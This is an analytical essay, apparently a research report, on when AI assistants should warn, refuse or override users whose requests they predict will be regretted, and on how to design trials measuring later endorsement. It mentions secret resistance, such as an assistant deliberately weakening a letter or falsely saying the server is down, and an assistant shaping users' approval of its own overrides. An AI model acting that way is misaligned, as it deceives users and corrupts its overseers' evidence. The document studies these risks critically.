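| Decline to send it | Yes, if she can send it herself | Yes | Some effort, or a lot if she has no other way |
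| Delete it and report that it has gone | Often not | No | Possibly the new job, and her trust |

Milder responses, such as warnings, are useful at much lower probabilities of regret than overrides are. Suppose that each warning causes 0.2 points of annoyance, and that 60 per cent of the people who would regret a request drop it when warned, while everyone else carries on. If the detector's 670 alarms trigger warnings instead of overrides, 108 people avoid a mistake. This gains 1,080 points and loses 134 to annoyance, whereas overriding the same 670 people produced a large loss.

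A good warning also makes overriding harder to justify, because it already saves many of the people an override would save. In this example, an override is better than obeying when *p* exceeds 0.47, but better than warning only when *p* exceeds 0.76. If nobody heeded warnings, the second threshold would fall to slightly under 0.47. Dworkin's demand for the least restrictive alternative follows from the arithmetic here.

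Kanwal and Tran distinguish the action a system chooses from the structure of the interaction, which designers set. An email program that holds every message for 30 seconds is an example of structure. It treats all users alike and doesn't need to predict who is angry. An assistant that holds only the messages it classifies as rash may catch more mistakes, but it judges the sender each time.

Declining to help is usually much milder than acting against someone. If an assistant won't send a user's letter, she can still send it herself and is no worse off than without an assistant, whereas deleting the letter leaves her worse off. The difference shrinks as people depend more on their assistants. If she can't operate her email without one, a refusal also prevents her from sending the letter. Stopping halfway can do more damage than either obeying or refusing at the start, as when an agent cancels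 someone's lease and then declines to sign the new one.

Secret resistance is the hardest kind to defend. An assistant could deliberately write a weak resignation letter, or falsely claim that the mail server is down. The woman can't correct a decision she doesn't know about, and she may act on the false belief that her employer has her notice. Her later approval would mean little unless someone first told her what the assistant had done.

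All of this assumes the assistant is protecting the user from herself. If the letter threatens a colleague, the threshold rule doesn't apply, because the reason to refuse is the colleague's safety. Many requests involve both kinds of harm, so it helps to ask whether the danger to others would by itself justify a refusal. Otherwise a developer can make a paternalistic refusal look better justified by mentioning a remote risk to someone else.

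### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions.

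A model that looks beyond the instructions might start replacing them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's answer, which uses a case much like the resignation letter, in which a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. OpenAI wants its model, GPT, to raise such considerations where appropriate and help the user think, but not to treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI's stated reason is that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency. As Mowshowitz reads the policy, GPT should warn people that they are making a mistake and then let them make it.

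Under this policy, a prediction of regret can justify a question or a warning but not an override, however high *p* is in the threshold rule. The system therefore won't make some overrides that users would have welcomed. In return, nobody has to trust the model's estimates of *p* and *B*, and users know in advance that their decision will stand.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A difficult case might be a user who has read the warning and insists on sending the email, but whose messages suggest that he is drunk and so perhaps unfit to make that decision.

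OpenAI's earlier post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives another reason for deference. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for a vast number of people. It therefore keeps a small set of rules that users can't change, mostly against contributing to catastrophes, direct physical harm or crime, and leaves the rest adjustable. A user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without first having to defend the idea ethically.

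OpenAI does make exceptions for the user's own safety. The version of the Spec published a year earlier (OpenAI, 2025) lists providing self-harm instructions as an example of the harm a model might do by simply obeying. The company also has additional safeguards for users under 18. These exceptions fit the threshold rule reasonably well, since death is a very large and irreversible loss.

The March post also describes guidance on side effects, which favours reversible actions over irreversible ones. Mowshowitz notes with regret that in October OpenAI moved this guidance to a level that users can explicitly override, so a user can ask GPT to be less careful when acting for her.

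Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* is written mainly for Claude and describes the values and character the company hopes it will have. The January 2026 text asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, but also to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. When a legal activity endangers only the person asking, Claude should generally lean towards that person's autonomy. So although the two companies disagree about how to shape a model, they would probably want their models to handle the angry email in the same way.

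Neither document is evidence of what the models do. OpenAI writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of its current models, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution.

### Deferring or stepping in

One argument for deference is that, as OpenAI notes, a model can rely only on what it observes in the interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. The woman may have discussed resigning with her husband every weekend for a year and written only the letter in anger. An assistant with access to years of her email would know more, but no one has yet shown that such access would let it predict better what individuals will endorse, and many people would object to the surveillance.

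An error does more harm when an AI system repeats it across many users. A doctor who detains people too readily affects only his own patients, and a colleague might decide differently. If a popular assistant wrongly treats blunt writers as angry, it will delay their letters everywhere. The company can also correct the error for everyone at once, which no profession can do, but only if it looks for the error. It can't rely on complaints, because people who never learn that their message was late won't complain.

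People who expect an assistant to interfere may also stop being candid with it. Dainius Pūras made the same argument about psychiatry, saying that the threat of compulsion frightens people away from seeking help. A user can avoid scrutiny much more easily than a patient can, by saying that the letter is for a novel or by switching to another product. The assistant could then not even warn her.

Critics of deference argue that obeying a request is not neutral when the assistant has helped to shape it. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how people treat chatbots as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner. They found that this use grew between 2023 and 2026 in public records of 68,000 prompts. They also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, who were often unaware of how much they used chatbots this way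 and were dissatisfied when they saw the analysis. A user who asks for a verdict on their marriage may therefore be making a request they would not endorse.

This is a good argument for intervening in some way, but not for overriding people. The donors changed their view of their own behaviour because somebody showed them information about it, without blocking any prompts. Most of the harm Sharma and colleagues describe came from a chatbot flattering users' beliefs or scripting their messages. An assistant could avoid this harm by disagreeing honestly, or by asking what the user wants to say before drafting anything. The researchers warn that an AI risks disempowering users if it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, even if it means well.

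Overrides that users request in advance avoid most of the objections. A user could, while calm, set her assistant to hold any message to her employer written after 11 p.m., much as a patient writes a self-binding directive. Her instruction is evidence that *p* is high, and she will probably mind less when the assistant follows it. If *A* falls from 2 to 0.5, the threshold in the starting example drops from 0.47 to 0.37. The assistant would also be following her instructions rather than guessing what she wants. She would still need a way to send urgent messages, and some users will misuse it.

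Emergencies are the other exception. About one in 300 of the conversations in *Who's in Charge?* had signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and Sharma and colleagues think that immediate safety should then come before empowerment. The system can't wait to see whether a user regrets a request she may not survive. But the most forceful response may not be the safest. In Allegheny County, admitting patients to hospital in borderline cases seems to have raised their risk of death. If a suicidal person asks about overdoses, a chatbot that refuses and ends the conversation may leave her alone. It may do more good to withhold the dose just as firmly but keep talking and help her reach someone.

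## How to test whether users endorse an AI system's overrides

A developer can apply the threshold rule only if it knows roughly how many users later endorse being overruled. No published study seems to have measured this for any AI system by asking people, days or weeks after it blocked or refused their requests, whether that was right. Several trials of AI advice and refusals come close, however, and a developer could adapt their methods.

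### The closest existing studies

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran one of the largest such studies, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people in Britain talk to the language model GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95 per cent answered again two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group.

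People who had followed the advice rated its value about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had not. The gap was just as large among people who had only talked about hobbies, and average well-being at the follow-up did not differ between the groups, so the higher ratings do not by themselves show later endorsement. Participants were also free to ignore the advice, so the trial did not test overrides.

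A more recent trial, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most discussed personal dilemmas with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged their views, and the rest used no AI. The researchers chose topics where people might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants found the agreeing AI more helpful and were more willing to act on its advice, but those who used it became less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). In a separate study, 500 people briefly tried all three, and 54.6 per cent wanted to carry on with the agreeing AI.

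A challenge is only a warning, and the reported results don't include what people later thought of being challenged. Still, dropout did not differ significantly between the groups, which shows that people will stay for weeks in a study where an AI disagrees with them.

Research on refusals has mostly measured immediate reactions. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly varied how often an AI refused to answer and whether it explained why. Their 599 participants were most satisfied with true answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate. Explanations helped only when refusals were rare. The AI refused because it lacked reliable information, not to protect anyone. But a company that trained a model on such ratings would reward it for making things up, much as immediate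 feedback did with the shopping chatbot.

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, did ask about lasting effects. They showed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals scenarios in which a chatbot refused to help someone who wanted mental health support. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, the average rating was 3.49 for the short-term effect and 4.07 for the long-term effect. On average, respondents expected the harm to fade but not to become much of a benefit. These were predictions about scenarios, which the researchers had drawn largely from complaints in the news and on Reddit. Only 13 of the users had experienced such a refusal themselves.

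### Running a trial

Suppose a company's assistant holds late-night messages to employers until morning if its detector predicts that the sender will regret them. The company could test this feature as follows:

1. Users state their goals when they join the study, and the company logs each request before the assistant responds.
2. Whenever the detector flags a message, software decides at random whether the assistant holds it or sends it.
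3. Researchers ask both groups matching questions after a day, a month and six months.
4. They try to reach everyone they assigned, including people who have left the service.
5. They report users' views of the result, the decision and the manner separately.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful precedent for the first step. In this Google DeepMind trial, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. They had all filled in a long survey about their lives and personalities beforehand, so the chatbot could not influence their answers. A trial of overrides needs goals that somebody can check later, such as "stay until my bonus arrives in March" or "leave this job by summer". The log also matters because people's memories can shift afterwards, as the Ontario smokers' memories seem to have done.

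Psychiatrists have already randomly assigned patients to compulsory treatment, though random assignment is the step that sounds most objectionable. *Community treatment orders* describes the OCTET trial in England, which tested compulsory supervision of patients after they leave hospital. The researchers asked clinical teams to refer every patient for whom they were proposing an order, then randomly chose which of them would receive one. Both groups therefore consisted of people whom doctors would otherwise have overridden, and a trial of an AI system should compare users selected in the same way. The researchers started as soon as the law came into force, because clinicians elsewhere had quickly formed strong opinions about such orders. A company should likewise run its trial before its staff are convinced that the feature works.

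The orders made no difference to how many patients returned to hospital. Curtis (2014), in *OCTET does not demonstrate a lack of effectiveness for community treatment orders*, argues that the trial enrolled the wrong patients and that psychiatrists probably did not use their new powers assertively. Both problems are easier to avoid with software, which can enrol every flagged message from participants, so that nobody picks the easy cases, and log whether the assistant held each one. Each user should stay in the same group throughout, because users can't clearly judge either policy if the assistant sometimes holds their messages and sometimes sends them.

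Users should agree to all this in advance. Asking for consent afterwards, as the Berlin researchers did, would be unacceptable here because holding a message could lead to someone losing a job. But people who hate being overruled will tend to decline, just as the most attached users stayed out of the Facebook experiment. The company should report how many declined and not assume that they would have answered like the people who joined.

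The questions might look like this:

| What users judge | If the assistant held the message | If the assistant sent it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Are you better or worse off than if it had sent your message at once? | Are you better or worse off than if it had held your message until morning? |
| Decision | Given what it knew that night, was it right to hold your message? | Given what it knew that night, was it right to send your message? |
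| Manner | Did it tell you clearly what it was doing, and treat you with respect? | The same question |

Users in the second group may say that sending was right simply because they had asked for it. Researchers should therefore also ask everyone whether the assistant should have sent the message at once, warned them first, or held it until morning. If many people whose messages were sent at once say the assistant should have held them, this is strong evidence for the feature. The question should include the warning because someone may prefer a hold to immediate sending, but prefer a warning to either.

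Asking users more than once guards against relying on their first impressions. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared a goal-setting chatbot with a control condition. Immediately afterwards, people who had used the chatbot were more willing to recommend the experience than the control group, by 0.86 standard deviations. Two weeks later, the difference was only 0.32. Before the trial starts, the company should state which time counts most, perhaps one month. Otherwise it could pick whichever of the three times gave the highest approval.

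Both groups have to answer at the same times, because people change over time anyway. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot. Among people who answered a month later, distress had fallen by 9.84 points in the chatbot group and by 7.26 points in the control group. Without the control group, the chatbot's effect would have looked about four times as large as the 2.58-point difference between the groups. In the Google DeepMind trial, much of the change in how people saw the AI also came from using it repeatedly, not from the personalisation the researchers were testing.

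Reaching people who have left takes more effort. Akbulut and colleagues excluded participants who missed a daily session, though they did debrief people who had completed only part of the study. That rule is understandable in a study of repeated conversations, but in a trial of overrides it could remove the angriest users. Researchers should collect a contact address outside the service at the start and pay everyone who answers, including people who have stopped using the product.

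Some outcomes don't depend on replies. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) compared how often patients who had and hadn't used a medical chatbot visited the clinic three to six months later, and found no difference. A company can similarly compare how many people in each group closed their accounts or turned the feature off.

### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that 60 per cent of people whose messages the assistant held later say it was right to hold them, and 50 per cent of people whose messages it sent say it was right to send them. To tell these rates apart, a trial needs enough answers that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The usual conventions are a *5 per cent significance level*, meaning that a trial will find a difference one time in twenty when none exists, and *80 per cent power*, meaning that it will detect a real difference of the expected size four times in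 five. If *o* and *h* are the two rates, the number of answers needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*o*(1 − *o*) + *h*(1 − *h*)] / (*o* − *h*)².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, this gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 answers per group. If only half of the participants reply, the company has to assign about 770 people to each group.

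| Endorsement rates | Answers needed per group | People per group if half reply |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 91 | 182 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 770 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,562 | 3,124 |

A sample of 1,540 people is not large for a big company. The detector in the earlier example raised 670 alarms for every 10,000 requests, so about 23,000 requests from different users would supply enough participants. Recruiting twice as many people makes up for missing answers, but it doesn't correct the bias if annoyed users are the ones who don't reply. The company would therefore do better to spend money on getting replies than on recruiting more people. If it kept 95 per cent of its participants, as the UK trial did, it would need only about 406 per group.

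A difference that is large enough to detect may still be too small to justify the feature. With rates of 60 and 50 per cent, between 10 and 50 of every 100 users would be glad only if the assistant held their message, and between 0 and 40 would be glad only if it sent it. Using the values from the resignation letter, the first group gains 10 each, the second loses 5 each, and everyone loses a further 2 from being overruled. If the remaining users have no other gain or loss, the average override is worth between −1 and +1, so the trial would not show whether users were better off, even though it had detected a real difference.

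The worst case is that as many people as possible would be glad either way, so that the override helps only the 10 per cent who make up the gap. If *B* is the gain, *A* the cost of being overruled, and *B* is larger than the loss to people who are wrongly overruled, overriding is sure to break even only when

*o* − *h* ≥ *A* / *B*.

Here that is 2/10, or 20 percentage points. The company should plan its trial to show a gap of more than 20 points, not just one above zero. If the true rates were 80 and 50 per cent, the trial would need about 322 answers per group. A smaller gap might still justify the feature, but only with better evidence about who benefits.

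### Preventing the system from producing its own approval

Even with random assignment, if the assistant holds users' messages and then persuades them that it was right to do so, approval will rise only in that group, and researchers will count the increase as a benefit.

Using an AI can change people's preferences even if they didn't choose to use it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers asked participants whether they would turn to an AI or a human with personal issues, then told them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. According to the paper's full title, AI support "shifts preferences even when it is not" chosen. Without the earlier answers, nobody could tell how far these preferences had moved.

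Researchers can use the goals recorded at the start in the same way. People who don't know which group a user was in could judge whether she achieved what she said she wanted. Suppose she wrote that she wanted to leave her job by summer, the assistant held her resignation, and in autumn she is still there and says the assistant was right. She may have learned something good about the job, so one case proves nothing. But if 30 per cent of users with held messages approve despite missing their goals, compared with 10 per cent of users whose messages went out, the company should read the conversations that took place between users recording their goals and giving their approval.

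Another safeguard is to let people undo the override and count how many do. Every held message should have a "send now" button, and the company should record how quickly users press it. Not pressing it is weak evidence of approval, for the same reasons that staying in a default pension is. At the end of the study, researchers can also ask users whether the assistant should keep holding such messages and follow their answers, as the energy company did with households' choices.

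A working button makes the trial's results harder to interpret, because some people in the first group will send their messages within seconds. Researchers should still analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, because dropping the people who pressed the button would remove those who objected most. If 30 per cent press it at once and the hold has no effect on them, a 10-point difference shrinks to about 7 points, and the trial needs roughly twice as many people.

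Finally, someone other than the assistant should collect the answers. One reason is that people might politely give a machine higher ratings when it asks about itself. In a small 1994 experiment, people rated a computer tutor 5.6 when the same computer asked them and 4.5 when an identical computer in another room did. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 either way. Heyselaar suspects that people are polite only to technology that is still new to them. If so, the effect could last for a while with chatbots.

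The stronger reason to use a separate survey with fixed wording is that it takes control of the questioning away from the assistant, which matters even if politeness doesn't affect users' answers. An assistant that asks users to judge its own overrides can choose when to ask, how to phrase the question and what to remind them of first. If the developer also trains it on the answers, it has an incentive to make these choices in ways that get favorable answers.

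The company also has an interest in the result. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), Cachia, Zhao and colleagues tested a well-being app. Two of the authors worked for the company that made the app and a third held shares in it, so the authors without such ties led recruitment and data collection. In a trial of overrides, outsiders could likewise lead recruitment and data collection. They could also keep the data and publish their analysis plan before the system holds the first message.

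### What can't be randomised

No company should randomly decide whether its AI system complies when a suicidal user asks for a lethal dose, or when a request is illegal or would endanger other people. So a trial can't compare overriding the user with doing what they asked in the cases where the argument for overriding is strongest.

Researchers can still randomise *how* the system refuses. It would withhold the dose information from every user in crisis, but one group might get a short message with a helpline number and the other a chatbot that keeps talking and helps them call someone. Clinicians would first have to agree that both responses are acceptable. The trial could show which kind of refusal people later prefer and which keeps more of them safe, but not how they would have judged being given the information.

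For less dangerous requests that a company is unwilling to randomise, it could compare users just above and just below the detector's cut-off. If the assistant holds messages that score 80 or more for predicted regret, a message scoring 79 is probably much like one scoring 80, but only the second is held. This comparison works only if users can't adjust their messages to stay below the cut-off. Like the study of strict and lenient doctors in Pittsburgh, it covers only borderline cases. Comparing users before and after the company introduces a feature is weaker still, because the product, the users and the news may also have changed.

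Interviews are useful for finding out what to ask. Tang and colleagues interviewed 16 users and mental health professionals, and concluded that people's experience of a refusal starts with what they expected from the chatbot and continues after the conversation, for example when they follow up a referral. But a sample of 16 is too small to show how common any reaction is. Conversation logs cover far more people but miss regret that users never mention. Sharma and colleagues call for interviews and randomised trials to supplement the logs.

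Even a permissible trial can hurt people, so it should start small. In a two-day pilot with 119 people before the Google DeepMind trial, the chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, and the researchers changed its instructions. An independent board should be able to stop a trial early if one group is coming to harm. The board should track deaths, hospital admissions and lost jobs as well as approval, because a survey of users could easily miss such harms, as it could have in Allegheny County.
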